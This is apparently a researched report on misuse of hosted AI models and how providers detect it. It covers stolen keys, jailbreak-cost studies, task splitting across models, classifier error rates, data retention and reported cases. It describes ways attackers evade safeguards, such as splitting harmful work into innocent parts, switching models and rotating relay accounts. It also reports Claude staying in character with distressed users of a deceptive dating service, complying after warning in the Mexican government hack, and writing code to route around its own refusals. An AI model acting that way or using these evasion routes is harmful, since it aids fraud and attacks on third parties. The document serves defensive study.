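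When customers reach a model through a cloud company, that company may check for misuse instead of the model's developer. On Azure, only authorised Microsoft employees can read flagged requests, so OpenAI depends on Microsoft to notice misuse of its models there.

Microsoft advises customers to replace their keys regularly. Suppose a company replaces its keys every 30 days, and a thief takes one at a random point in that period. The replacement would cut a three-week attack short about 70% of the time. Replacing keys would help much less if the thief still had access to a supplier's systems, because the company would have to give the supplier its new key.

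The contracts put much of the risk on the customer. Microsoft's customer agreement, much like Anthropic's commercial terms, makes the customer responsible for any use that breaks the agreement. A provider may still refund the charges. If it doesn't, it gets paid for the thief's requests, which gives it less financial reason to look for them.

Microsoft says its staff and outside lawyers spent months on the Storm-2139 case. It put its losses at more than $5,000, but that is only the threshold for suing under the American computer fraud law, so the real total could be far higher. The celebrities in the images and the French retail chain were also harmed, and they could not have prevented it by protecting a key.

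## Why do models help with work that the rules forbid?

Someone with an account, whether opened, rented or stolen, still has to get the model to do what they want. Despite trained refusals and safety classifiers, people with bad intentions get a lot of help. Some evade a safeguard that should have stopped them. Others ask only for things that look harmless individually, or do dual-use work that the provider decided not to block. Better refusals and classifiers would make evasion harder, but they can do little about requests that look harmless and nothing about work the provider has chosen to allow.

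### Getting past a safeguard

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its safeguards forbid, and a universal jailbreak works for many forbidden requests. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has a red team that attacks systems to find their weaknesses. UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025) reports that the time this team needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. The researchers still found weaknesses in every system they tested.

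In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the red team also got hacking tips out of what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot in only about six hours.

The effort needed to break a model's restrictions depends heavily on the subject. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the head of the red team said that one model took about five hours to break for a narrow set of biological requests but only about ten minutes for other harmful ones. Companies have concentrated on making their models resist a few kinds of misuse, so a model that is hard to break on biology may be easy to break on other subjects.

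In July 2026, the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which tested four leading models and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse, and the costs differed by a factor of more than a hundred. If $14,000 is the top of that range, the least secure model cost less than $140 to jailbreak. A gang that extorts companies could easily afford $14,000, and anyone who can't could try a model that costs less to jailbreak.

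These tests measure what skilled attackers can do. Real offenders often need much less skill, judging by *Keep going bro, you've got this*, an August 2026 study by Cisco's security research group, Talos. Talos collected logs that AI tools such as Claude Code and Gemini had left on the computers of people involved in fraud, break-ins and the search for software flaws. It concluded that safeguards "did not provide much protection". Most of these people got the models to comply without sophisticated methods, and Talos saw the same problem across models and platforms.

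One model refused to help build a tool for flooding targets with traffic, but only after it had written the basic software. The operator seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions that could send the traffic. Another operator met a refusal and switched to a model that had no such safeguards. We can't tell from these logs how often safeguards fail, because they come only from people whose files Talos happened to find, and anyone who gave up after a refusal would have left less to find.

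### Harmless parts of a harmful job

When a forbidden job has a hard but innocent part and an easy but harmful part, a user can give the hard part to a capable hosted model, which has no reason to refuse it, and the easy part to a weaker open-weight model that refuses nothing. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, argue that people can therefore misuse a set of models even when each is safe on its own, either because it refuses harmful requests or because it isn't capable enough to do the whole job.

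In the formal version of the attack, the attacker queries the models in sequence and can use earlier answers in later requests. The attacker wins by getting an output with the forbidden property from any of the models. Developers usually test one model at a time, which covers only an attacker who has access to no other model.

Jones and colleagues tried this with 300 programming tasks in which the attacker wanted a working program with a particular security flaw hidden in it. Claude 3 Opus, the hosted model, never produced one alone because it almost always refused. Llama 2 70B, the open-weight model, succeeded in 2% of the tasks, or 3% when it wrote the program and added the flaw in separate steps. When Claude wrote an ordinary program and Llama added the flaw, they succeeded in 43%.

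That pair showed the largest gain. Mistral 7B, another open-weight model, scored 24% alone and 50% with Claude's help, so the benefit depends on what the weak model can already do. GPT-4 judged the results and Claude wrote the programming questions, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But grading errors are unlikely to explain a jump from 3% to 43%.

Claude had only written ordinary programs, so training it to refuse more reliably wouldn't have prevented this unless it refused ordinary programming too. The argument holds only if the attacker can't do the job himself, or can't do it at the scale he wants. A good programmer could hide a flaw in a program without help from either model.

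People already split forbidden work into smaller tasks. Anthropic describes an Iranian user who built malicious software and fake login pages on free Claude accounts. Claude refused nine out of ten of his openly malicious requests, but refused less consistently when he broke the work into small pieces and spread them over several sessions. Cisco Talos found a toolkit that divided break-ins among more than a dozen AI agents, none of which was given the whole objective. Its operators broke into several organisations, mainly in Southeast Asia, and Talos saw little or no sign that any model had objected.

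### Measuring task splitting

In January 2025 a man blew up a vehicle outside a hotel in Las Vegas, injuring seven people. He was the only one who died. He had asked ChatGPT questions such as how fast certain ammunition travels and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) use the case to argue that safety tests measure the wrong thing. Most tests check whether a model refuses openly dangerous questions, but the man apparently didn't need to ask any.

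To measure how much splitting helps, the researchers needed questions that weak models couldn't answer and strong models would refuse. Existing tests didn't work because Claude answered more than 99.9% of the questions in a leading test of dangerous knowledge without refusing. So the researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite questions from that test to make them more harmful. They kept a question if three strong models agreed on the answer, Claude refused it, and weak models got it wrong in at least four of five attempts. About 1% of the candidates passed, leaving 50 questions on biology and 15 on cybersecurity.

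The attacker in the experiment was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. It broke each question into parts, sent them to the strong model, and used the replies to choose an answer. It could call the strong model up to 12 times per question. The table shows the percentage of biology questions answered correctly. The figure for splitting is from the better of two versions.

| Strong model | Asked directly | Best of four jailbreaks | Task splitting |
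|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3 | 47 | 46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15 | 67 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 42 | 71 | 74 |
| o3-mini | 78 | 86 | 82 |
| o3 | 31 | 57 | 69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65 | 89 | 82 |
| GPT-5 | 1 | 19 | 51 |

Splitting made the biggest difference for GPT-5, which refused nearly every direct question and resisted jailbreaks well. Splitting also worked clearly better than the jailbreaks on o3. For the other five models, the best jailbreak worked about as well as splitting or better. Splitting helped less on the cybersecurity questions, partly because the models refused fewer of those to begin with.

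The questions were multiple choice with four options, so random guessing would get about 25% right. If the attacker knew some answers and guessed the rest, a score of 51% would mean he knew about a third of them. Qwen scored between 28% and 33% when it split the questions and answered all the parts itself. GPT-5's help therefore added roughly 20 percentage points, much less than the full rise from 1% to 51%. GPT-5 still refused or failed to answer about half of the parts.

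An attacker gains less from a hosted model's help if he already has a strong open-weight model. Qwen3-235B answered 73% of the questions both alone and with GPT-5's help, though it reached 85% with Gemini 2.5. A Qwen3 model helped set the answer key, which may have raised Qwen3-235B's score. Llama 3.1 405B, which refused some of the questions, went from 34% alone to 71% with GPT-5's help.

### A defence that remembers

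Brown and colleagues then tested whether Llama Guard, an open-weight safety classifier, could spot the split requests. They measured how often it rated part of a forbidden question as more suspicious than part of a permitted one. Guessing would get this right half the time. Llama Guard got it right 60% of the time for split requests and 71% for jailbreaks. After training on examples of the same attacks, it reached 76% and 89%. The permitted questions covered similar subjects, so this was harder than picking out the same requests from everyday traffic.

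A provider can catch more misuse by examining a user's requests together instead of one at a time. Brown and colleagues propose a defence that keeps up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests and has a model read them together. A simpler system that rereads only the latest requests can miss an attacker whose harmful requests are few and far apart.

Remembering past requests raised the small classifier's score only slightly, from 76% to 79%, but raised the score of a larger model, Llama 3 70B, from 71% to 86%. The larger model then ranked the attacker below the innocent user 14% of the time instead of 29%. These scores don't measure how much of his task an attacker can finish before the system flags him.

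False alarms remained common. With the threshold set to catch 90% of the harmful cases, only 13% to 19% of the flags were correct. The system would flag between four and seven innocent users for every attacker, and real traffic probably contains a smaller share of attackers than the test did. Judging requests one at a time was even worse when one request in a hundred was harmful, with only 1.5% of flags correct.

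The defence also relies on all of a person's requests coming from the same account. Brown and colleagues didn't measure what happens when an attacker changes accounts. They argue that new accounts take money and effort, and that frequent switching may look suspicious. They also cite an espionage campaign in which the attackers had split their work into plausible requests. Anthropic stopped it partly by banning the accounts. That case shows that a provider can sometimes link such requests, but not how often it fails to.

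The trade in accounts weakens their argument. One shop in Cheng's report charged $20 for a new verified identity, and a relay's customers don't need to buy one. If the relay with 50 accounts and 500 customers sent an attacker's 12 requests through 12 different accounts, each of those accounts' histories would contain only one of his requests, and the provider would again have to judge requests one at a time.

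### The dating apps

Harm can also depend on facts that don't appear in the conversation. Anthropic reports that a Chinese app studio used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play many of the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. During two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 invented personas, which had talked to at least 25,000 people. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages in that time, an average of up to about 94 per person.

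Customers paid for messages and matches with coins they bought in the app. About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio paid to make video calls and follow customers on social media, which made the other profiles more believable. A model from another company suggested replies for these workers, and a third model made profile pictures, so each provider saw only part of the operation.

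Within any one chat, Claude was playing a character, as many legitimate companion apps ask it to do. Flirting may not harm someone who knows he is talking to a machine, but these customers were harmed because they thought they were paying to meet people. According to Anthropic, no exchange showed the deception or how the studio made money.

That gives the safeguards slightly too much credit. The studio's instructions told Claude never to reveal that it was automated and to deflect requests for photos and video calls. A companion app might give similar instructions to keep a story going, so they didn't prove fraud, but they were a reason to look closer. In a small number of the chats that Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character anyway, even though some of those customers had mentioned a serious illness or acute distress. Better refusals might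 have helped in those chats, but the chats still wouldn't have shown how large the operation was.

A purchasing manager in Moscow used Claude to find suppliers and write requests for quotes, likely for Russian government and defence customers. Anthropic says each request seemed ordinary on its own. But he also had Claude write briefings for his director that openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. A classifier that checked only a request for a quote would have missed this, but a reviewer who read the account's full history could have found it.

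### Work that the classifier allows

In three of Anthropic's cases, working scientists did biological research with possible medical uses that its classifier was never supposed to block. The classifier was meant to keep novices from learning how to make known biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists intended harm.

One scientist used Claude Opus 5 to write an entire grant application in about an hour. The application was for a state-associated laboratory that studied orthopoxviruses, a family that includes smallpox and mpox. The scientist reached Claude through a relay that served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages in a few days. The classifier let the work through because the application was explicitly about weakening a virus. Anthropic is concerned that the same knowledge could help someone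 preserve or strengthen a virus's ability to evade the immune system.

Another researcher used Claude to compile an atlas of animal venoms and develop software for designing new molecules based on them. He wanted to find painkillers, antidepressants and other medicines, but the same work could produce substances that paralyse people. The project was part of a state-supported research programme.

In the third case, a researcher used a computer to redesign toxins for a national programme, again with mostly medical aims. He wrote quarterly progress reports with Claude and told it to keep its descriptions of some substances vague. He might have been trying to hide something dangerous, but scientists also keep unpublished work confidential for ordinary reasons.

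The classifier hardly interfered with the venom and toxin work. Anthropic says this was by design, because the researchers were studying new compounds rather than known weapons. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts for breaking its region rules, which would not have been grounds for banning a scientist doing the same work in a supported country.

Anthropic's classifiers did better on work they were built to stop. A researcher planning experiments with bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but the classifiers limited him to two of the weakest Claude models. Anthropic judged that these gave him mainly clerical help.

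### Whether vetting solves the problem

Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't allow the good uses of such research while preventing the bad ones. It says trusted access programmes are the only safe way to offer its models' most advanced biological abilities.

The claim about classifiers is hard to dispute when a vaccine researcher and a weapon maker send the same text. Even a more accurate classifier would have to block both requests or allow both.

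Human experts, like models, can't always tell whether work is authorised. Cisco Talos examined 64 sessions in which a Portuguese-speaking operator used AI to test the security of Brazilian websites. Some evidence, including a test environment and a report attributed to a security company, pointed to legitimate consulting. Other evidence suggested that not all of the work was authorised. Authorisation depended on what the websites' owners had agreed to, which the logs didn't show.

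Still, two people with different aims rarely send exactly the same requests for weeks. Brown and colleagues got better results from remembering past requests, which suggests that a longer history can reveal something about a user's purpose, even if it can't prove it. Anthropic's cases show that its classifier was too narrow to judge these researchers, but not how well a system that read the whole history would have done.

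Vetting may also not settle the question of intent. It can establish who someone is and where they work, but a genuine scientist at a genuine laboratory may still do dangerous work. Anthropic mentions Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most of them thought they were doing basic or defensive research, so they could have answered every question about their intentions honestly and passed.

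If Anthropic had vetted the researchers in its three cases, it would probably have turned them away because of their country or institution. That may be a sensible precaution, but banning whole institutions would also block many harmless projects. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

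Vetting does offer accountability. As long as the vetted person doesn't share the account, the provider knows whom it is dealing with, can ask about the work, and can hold a named person or institution responsible. It can do none of this with an anonymous customer of a relay. A provider can also withhold a risky ability from everyone, but this sacrifices medical research that the ability might have helped. Anthropic has moved partway toward this with Claude Fable 5, whose safeguards restrict a wide range of dual-use biology.

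Anthropic has a commercial interest in its conclusion. Trusted access lets it sell abilities that it might otherwise have to withhold, and lets it decide which laboratories get them. Vetting also costs money and puts off some customers, which gives Anthropic some reason to conclude the opposite. Anthropic also chose the cases and withheld the names of the institutions, countries and biological agents, partly to protect the scientists. Without those details, an outside biologist can't check how dangerous the work was, or whether a better classifier could have told it apart from ordinary medical research.

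## What can a provider see, and what is hidden from it?

Most customers never go through vetting, so a provider has to work out from their traffic who is misusing its model. The provider has an enormous amount of traffic to search, but some of the data it needs is missing, often because it has promised customers not to keep that data.

### From a score to a ban

Detection starts with classifiers that score each request and answer for signs of misuse. A classifier needs only the text it is scoring, so it can run even if the provider stores nothing. A high score can block the request immediately or flag it for later attention. By default, OpenAI keeps logs for up to 30 days to monitor abuse of its API, and these may include both the text and the classifiers' results. If Anthropic's systems flag a chat as breaking its rules, Anthropic keeps the text for up to two years and the scores for up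 to seven, in both its consumer and commercial products.

Like task splitting, some jailbreak attempts become visible only when the provider looks at many requests together. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of one forbidden prompt, hoping one will work. To spot either, the provider has to store requests for a while, and 30 days may be too short. By the time a months-long project looks suspicious, the provider may have deleted the earliest requests.

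The provider also looks for accounts that belong together, which requires records about the accounts themselves, such as email addresses and login locations. Anthropic investigated the relay account whose customer wrote the grant application on orthopoxviruses. Its operator had opened it with a randomly generated email address shortly before using it, and logged in through proxies (intermediate servers) that a banned group of accounts had also used. These details connected the account to people Anthropic had already banned, although they had nothing to do with biology.

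Grouping can also find accounts that look innocent. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a small Russian team that was writing software for a swarm of attack drones. The team used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work, so a search for conversations about weapons would have found just one.

Employees may then read what the software has flagged. On Anthropic's most capable models, only a small group of approved reviewers can open a business customer's stored conversations, and only through a controlled route, for example after an automated flag. A tamper-proof log records each access. Reviewers need the text, and often the rest of the account's history to make sense of it.

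A provider that confirms misuse can ban the account and any others it has linked to the same person. In its weapons cases, Anthropic also passed information to other companies, and in some of those cases it set up extra monitoring for new accounts. For that monitoring, the provider must keep some record of the banned person to compare new accounts with.

A complaint about a harmful agent could start an investigation too, but the provider sees only calls to its model and may struggle to match the complaint to an account. Chocron and colleagues propose that an authorised body, such as the police, plant a distinctive string where the agent will read it, for example an unusual reference code in a support message. The agent passes the code on to the model, and the provider searches its logs from that time for the code to identify the account.

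In tests, this worked almost perfectly when the agent's operator wasn't trying to hide. If the operator rewrites incoming text to remove such codes, the method instead uses features that the agent needs for its task, such as a particular combination of topic and tone in a phone call. Both approaches require the provider to have kept its logs.

### Why most flags are wrong

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose a hypothetical provider has 10 million accounts, of which 1,000 (one in 10,000) are malicious. Its classifier flags 95% of the malicious accounts and mistakenly flags 0.5% of the others.

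The provider then has 950 correct flags and about 50,000 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its flags are correct. At ten minutes per flag, checking them all would take one employee roughly 1,060 eight-hour days. If the provider instead banned every flagged account automatically, it would ban more than 50 innocent customers for each malicious one.

Account signals can make flags much more accurate. Suppose 60% of malicious accounts, but only 1% of innocent ones, log in through a proxy that banned accounts have used. If the provider reviews only flagged accounts that also show this sign, it has about 1,070 accounts to check instead of 51,000. Of these, 570 are malicious and about 500 are innocent, so more than half of the flags are right.

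The number of malicious accounts that escape review also rises, from 50 in the first version to 430. If a thief used an established customer's key, that customer's account would probably be among them, because it has no connection to a banned one.

The calculation also assumes that the two signals' errors are independent, which may not be true. Security researchers, for example, might be more likely both to ask questions that trigger the classifier and to use proxies. If 10% of the wrongly flagged accounts showed the login sign instead of 1%, about 5,000 innocent accounts would still be flagged, and only about 10% of the remaining flags would be correct.

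### How classifiers do in public tests

The 95% and 0.5% figures were invented for the example, and outsiders have little data to replace them with. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) compared eleven systems for judging whether a prompt is harmful. Five were specialised safety products, and the other six were general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, that were simply asked to classify each prompt.

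The researchers collected 990 prompts and divided them into harmless, borderline and harmful, with 11 categories of harm. GPT-4 sorted them first, and two human experts reviewed the results. The researchers then made more than 5,000 disguised versions by changing how the text was written, wrapping the request in a story, or having another model rephrase it.

The table shows results for six of the systems, in percent. The paper's own table labels the two detection columns the other way round, but the paper's text and its breakdown by harm category fit the labels used here.

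| System | Plain harmful prompts detected | Disguised harmful prompts detected | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 87 | 87 | 1.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 79 | 90 | 6.2 |
| NeMo | 86 | 80 | 18.9 |
| Lakera Guard | 67 | 78 | 10.1 |
| Prompt Guard | 5 | 55 | 0.6 |
| LLM Guard | 0.2 | 80 | 0.0 |

LLM Guard caught most of the disguised prompts but almost none of the plain ones, apparently because it recognised the form of known jailbreaks rather than what the user was asking for. If its maker intended it only to catch jailbreaks, testing it on plain questions is a little unfair. But a company that relied on it alone would have had almost no protection from someone who asked directly.

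The "bitter lesson" of the title is an older idea in AI research that general methods with more computing power tend to beat specialised ones. Mariaccia and colleagues argue that it also applies to detecting misuse. Their results mostly support this, and even NeMo, the best of the specialised products, relied on GPT-3.5, a general model, for its judgements.

Models sometimes answered prompts that they could recognise as harmful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30% of the prompts that it classified as harmful in a separate check, and Mistral Large answered more than half. Having the model check each prompt before answering could therefore prevent some misuse, but the extra checks would cost money.

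GPT-4's false positive rate of 1.5% is per prompt, so if mistakes were independent, someone who sent 100 harmless prompts would have a 78% chance of triggering at least one false alarm. Real mistakes probably cluster around certain subjects and users, which would lower that figure. Still, a provider that banned people after one flag would soon lose many honest customers.

This study dates from 2025, and the models in it are now old. It covered only single text prompts, not conversations or the models' answers. The researchers also had no access to the monitors that companies such as Anthropic run on their own traffic, and those monitors may be much better. At the time, nobody had published a general evaluation of them, so outsiders had to rely on the providers' claims about how well they worked.

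### What providers agree not to keep

Because zero data retention leaves no stored text, a provider can check each request as it arrives but can't compare this week's requests with last week's. The provider still has account records, such as who the customer is and how much they use the model. OpenAI requires customers to get approval for zero retention and to make sure their own users follow the rules. Even with zero retention, OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse for manual review, because the law requires it to report such material.

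Customers have good reasons to want providers not to store their data. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, many work under rules about who may see certain information, such as privileged legal documents or drug safety reports. They may also have to notify their own clients and change contracts whenever another company stores their data. Text that a provider never stores also can't leak from its servers.

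Providers have a commercial reason to agree to zero data retention, because banks, hospitals and law firms might otherwise buy from a competitor. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says the company had heard its customers "loud and clear". The people whose medical or financial records are in those customers' requests also benefit, though they took no part in the negotiation.

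Cloud companies also hold some of the evidence. Anthropic says that when customers use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, the stored text stays with Amazon or Google. Someone who used both would leave part of their history with each. Routing services such as OpenRouter offer many companies' models through one account. The service knows who its customers are, but a model's developer may see only that requests come from the service. The developer can at least ask a legitimate service about a suspicious request, which it can't usefully do with an unauthorised relay.

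Ordinary apps cause a similar problem. If 40 forbidden requests arrive under the homework app's key, they could come from 40 curious pupils or from one persistent one. OpenAI lets customers attach a safety identifier to each request, a code that stays the same for each user without revealing who that user is. With these codes, OpenAI could distinguish the two cases. But the customer assigns the codes, so OpenAI depends on the customer's honesty. The operator of a relay has an incentive to leave them out or make them up.

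### The research platform that came back

In May 2026, Anthropic's biological safety classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The project would have altered chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes severe pain and fever, partly to study how it spreads and evades the immune system. The dual-use work was to take place at a military research institute. The classifier blocked every exchange connected with the application, but Anthropic was concerned enough to investigate who was behind it.

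It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. Many of the scientists were virologists connected with civilian or military institutions. The platform sent its traffic through the United States to get around the region restriction, and used a zero-retention service to hide the content. When Claude refused a sensitive request, the platform could send it to a competitor's model, which might answer it.

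The platform's developers also used Claude for their own programming, through resellers and false accounts that did not have zero retention. Anthropic's report suggests that the blocked application reached Anthropic outside the platform's usual channel. If so, Anthropic may have been able to investigate only because it had kept records of some of the activity.

Anthropic banned all the accounts it had connected with the platform, worked with partners to take down the relays, and warned other AI companies and governments. The operator returned within days, and within weeks he was developing the platform on consumer subscriptions registered under new identities, while the scientists kept using Claude through Anthropic's zero-retention partners.

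He also changed the platform to send biology questions to more permissive models from the start. Claude wrote much of the code for this, because the operator described the task as dealing with a model that refused too much. The chikungunya research continued, and Claude helped edit its written results.

By Anthropic's own account, its classifier and investigators worked as intended. The ban failed because the operator could replace his accounts and the scientists didn't depend on those accounts. To cut the scientists off, Anthropic would have needed its partners to identify which of their customers was the platform, and zero retention made that harder.

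### Monitoring without reading

In June 2026, Anthropic tried to limit this problem for its most capable models. Any business using Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 had to let Anthropic store its requests and answers for 30 days, even if it had zero retention for other models. Many regulated companies found this hard to accept. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that on 1 September Anthropic announced an alternative called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards.

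Under this system, the customer can keep the stored text in its own cloud account, protected by its own encryption keys. Anthropic runs software that searches a moving window of recent traffic for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for signs that someone has stolen a key. The software sends warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate them, so no one at Anthropic has to read the text. Anthropic doesn't charge for this, but the customer pays its cloud company for the storage.

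The customer's security team also now has to review the alerts, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out. With the same error rates as in the illustrative example, a bank with 20,000 employees would get about 100 false alarms and find one or two real offenders. That is manageable, and the bank's staff can easily find out things that Anthropic can't, such as whether an employee who asked about breaking into a server works on the bank's security testing team.

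The arrangement should therefore work well against a dishonest employee or a thief with a stolen key, but it is much weaker when the customer is the offender. If the research platform had held such an account itself, its operator would have received the warnings. If one of Anthropic's partners had received them, that partner could have investigated the platform and closed its account. Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention a separate warning to Anthropic, though *Covered Models* says that Anthropic's live classifiers and enforcement systems still apply to all traffic.

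OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, previewed in August 2026, deals more directly with dishonest customers. Automated systems read a customer's related requests together, and if they find misuse, OpenAI learns its type and severity but doesn't see the text. It can then restrict the account. The customer gets the full alert and can share the text with OpenAI to appeal. An innocent customer may still have to choose between losing its account and disclosing confidential material.

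Both systems require customers to trust that software can search their text without giving the provider's employees a way to read it. In his talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on this kind of infrastructure, describes ways to support that trust. One is remote attestation, which lets a customer check what software a distant computer is running. He also lists remaining problems, including appeals, incidents and software updates.

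Anthropic planned to introduce its system in stages from autumn 2026. Until it is ready, eligible companies can use Fable 5 and its successors with full zero retention for their internal business, and some products built on Claude can offer this option to their business customers. For these companies, Anthropic has temporarily given up the 30-day record it said it needed to detect the most serious misuse. It can end the arrangement if someone abuses it, but may find the abuse harder to notice without that record.

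OpenAI can also withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models. It may then store their text in encrypted logs that its employees don't read unless the law requires it. If it needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk, it can instead keep text flagged by its classifiers for employees to read. In both cases, OpenAI must first tell the customer in writing, which gives a customer who is misusing the model time to stop or move elsewhere.

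## Which misuse did providers miss, and who found it?

Providers publish reports about misuse they have stopped. Misuse they never noticed becomes public only when someone else finds it, such as a security company investigating a break-in or a journalist reading what the users have published.

The table lists six cases from 2025 and 2026. The provider announced the first four, and outsiders announced the last two.

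| Case | When it began | Who noticed, and when | What had happened by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion with Claude Code | By June 2025 | Anthropic, June 2025 | Criminals had stolen data and used it for extortion |
| Espionage by GTG-1002 | Probably September 2025 | Anthropic, mid-September 2025 | The group had targeted about 30 organisations |
| Espionage by GTG-20006 | No date given | Anthropic, by August 2026 | The group had targeted more than 20 organisations and stolen hundreds of gigabytes of data |
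| Romance scam in Indonesia | No date given | OpenAI, by February 2026 | The scammers were probably defrauding hundreds of people a month |
| Theft of Mexican government data | December 2025 | Gambit Security, by 24 February 2026 | The theft had reached nine agencies and millions of records |
| Chinese military research | 2025 or earlier | Reuters, summer 2026 | A military unit had used GPT-3.5 to help train its own model |

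Too many dates are missing to calculate an average delay, and most of the missing ones are from the providers' own cases. The delay was about two months in the Mexican case and at least several months in the Chinese one.

### What providers noticed themselves

Anthropic gives each hostile group it tracks a GTG (Generative Threat Group) number. Its *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes GTG-1002 to the Chinese state and says the company detected the group in mid-September 2025. The group's campaign appears to be the task-splitting one that Brown and colleagues cite. According to Fortune (2025), the attackers posed as a security company doing defensive tests. Claude then looked for valuable databases, wrote code to break in, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data, with little human supervision.

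Anthropic investigated for ten days and banned accounts as it identified them, so the group may have kept using some accounts during that time. MITRE, an American nonprofit that keeps a public catalogue of cyberattacks, dates the campaign to September 2025. If that is right, Anthropic noticed the campaign within about two weeks of its start. But Anthropic made the campaign public, so MITRE's date may only reflect when Anthropic found it.

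Other researchers had little to check this account against because Anthropic didn't publish technical traces, such as the attackers' internet addresses, that possible victims could have looked for in their own records. According to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest* (2026), independent researchers disputed the claims for that reason, and only Anthropic had detected the activity. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) also covered the dispute.

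In June 2025, Anthropic identified an extortion campaign that used Claude Code, its coding agent, and it reported the campaign in August (Anthropic, 2025). In both cases, the public learned of the misuse about two months after Anthropic did. Anthropic needs time to investigate, but unless it warned other providers privately, they could have missed the same criminals among their own users in the meantime.

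GTG-20006, a hacking group described in Anthropic's September 2026 report, did more damage before Anthropic stopped it. Anthropic says its evidence is consistent with the group being Midnight Blizzard, which CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* links to Russian state espionage. The group copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts and stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. Its AI agents also checked whether security products recognised its malware, and rewrote any that was detected.

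The same group broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi in hotels and used the companies' systems to attack guests' devices. Microsoft published a report on this method in July 2026, two months before Anthropic's report. Anthropic doesn't say when it first noticed the group, so outsiders can't tell which company was first or whether one helped the other. Microsoft may have known about the attacks on hotel guests without knowing that the attackers used Claude.

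OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam run by a network that was very likely based in Cambodia. The network advertised a dating service to Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. A chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist passed the men to scammers on Telegram, who persuaded them to pay for a series of "tasks". The scammers also had ChatGPT write daily reports that gave each victim a "kill" value, the amount they hoped to take in the final payment. Their own messages suggest they were targeting hundreds of people at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI couldn't verify this.

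A few scammers gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked ChatGPT for tax advice. Similarly, in Anthropic's Iranian cases, staff of state propaganda bodies used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to hide their location, but then named their employers in conversations with Claude. People who don't mention their work would be harder to find, so the cases that providers report may include a disproportionate number of careless people.

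OpenAI's report also describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The status reports also described a much larger effort to silence critics, with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models that the operators ran themselves. OpenAI learned about all this from one user's status reports and had no way of seeing most of the work directly.

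### What outsiders found

Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, revealed the Mexican theft in February 2026. According to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), the attacker wrote to Claude in Spanish and asked it to act as an elite hacker. Claude found weaknesses in government networks, wrote programs to exploit them and worked out how to automate the theft. Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* reports that Claude at first warned the user about malicious intent, but later complied and carried out thousands of commands on government computers.

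Anthropic stopped the activity and banned the accounts after investigating Gambit's claims, which suggests that Gambit noticed the misuse first, though Anthropic may have had warnings it hadn't yet acted on. Claude's objection in the conversation text was a sign of misuse, but a model's objection doesn't necessarily reach anyone at the provider.

The early accounts also underestimated the theft. Claims Journal reported that it lasted about a month, but Live Science later gave an end date of mid-February and a total of nine agencies. Gambit counted 195 million identities among the stolen records, which is more than Mexico's population, so some entries must be duplicates or belong to people who have died or moved away. Researchers disagree about whether one person or a small group was responsible. According to Live Science, the attackers used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as well as Claude Code, so two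 providers had a chance to notice.

Investigators had better evidence here than in the GTG-1002 case, because they recovered a forensic record of the attack. Without such a record, a victim may know that someone stole its data but not that the thief used a hosted model.

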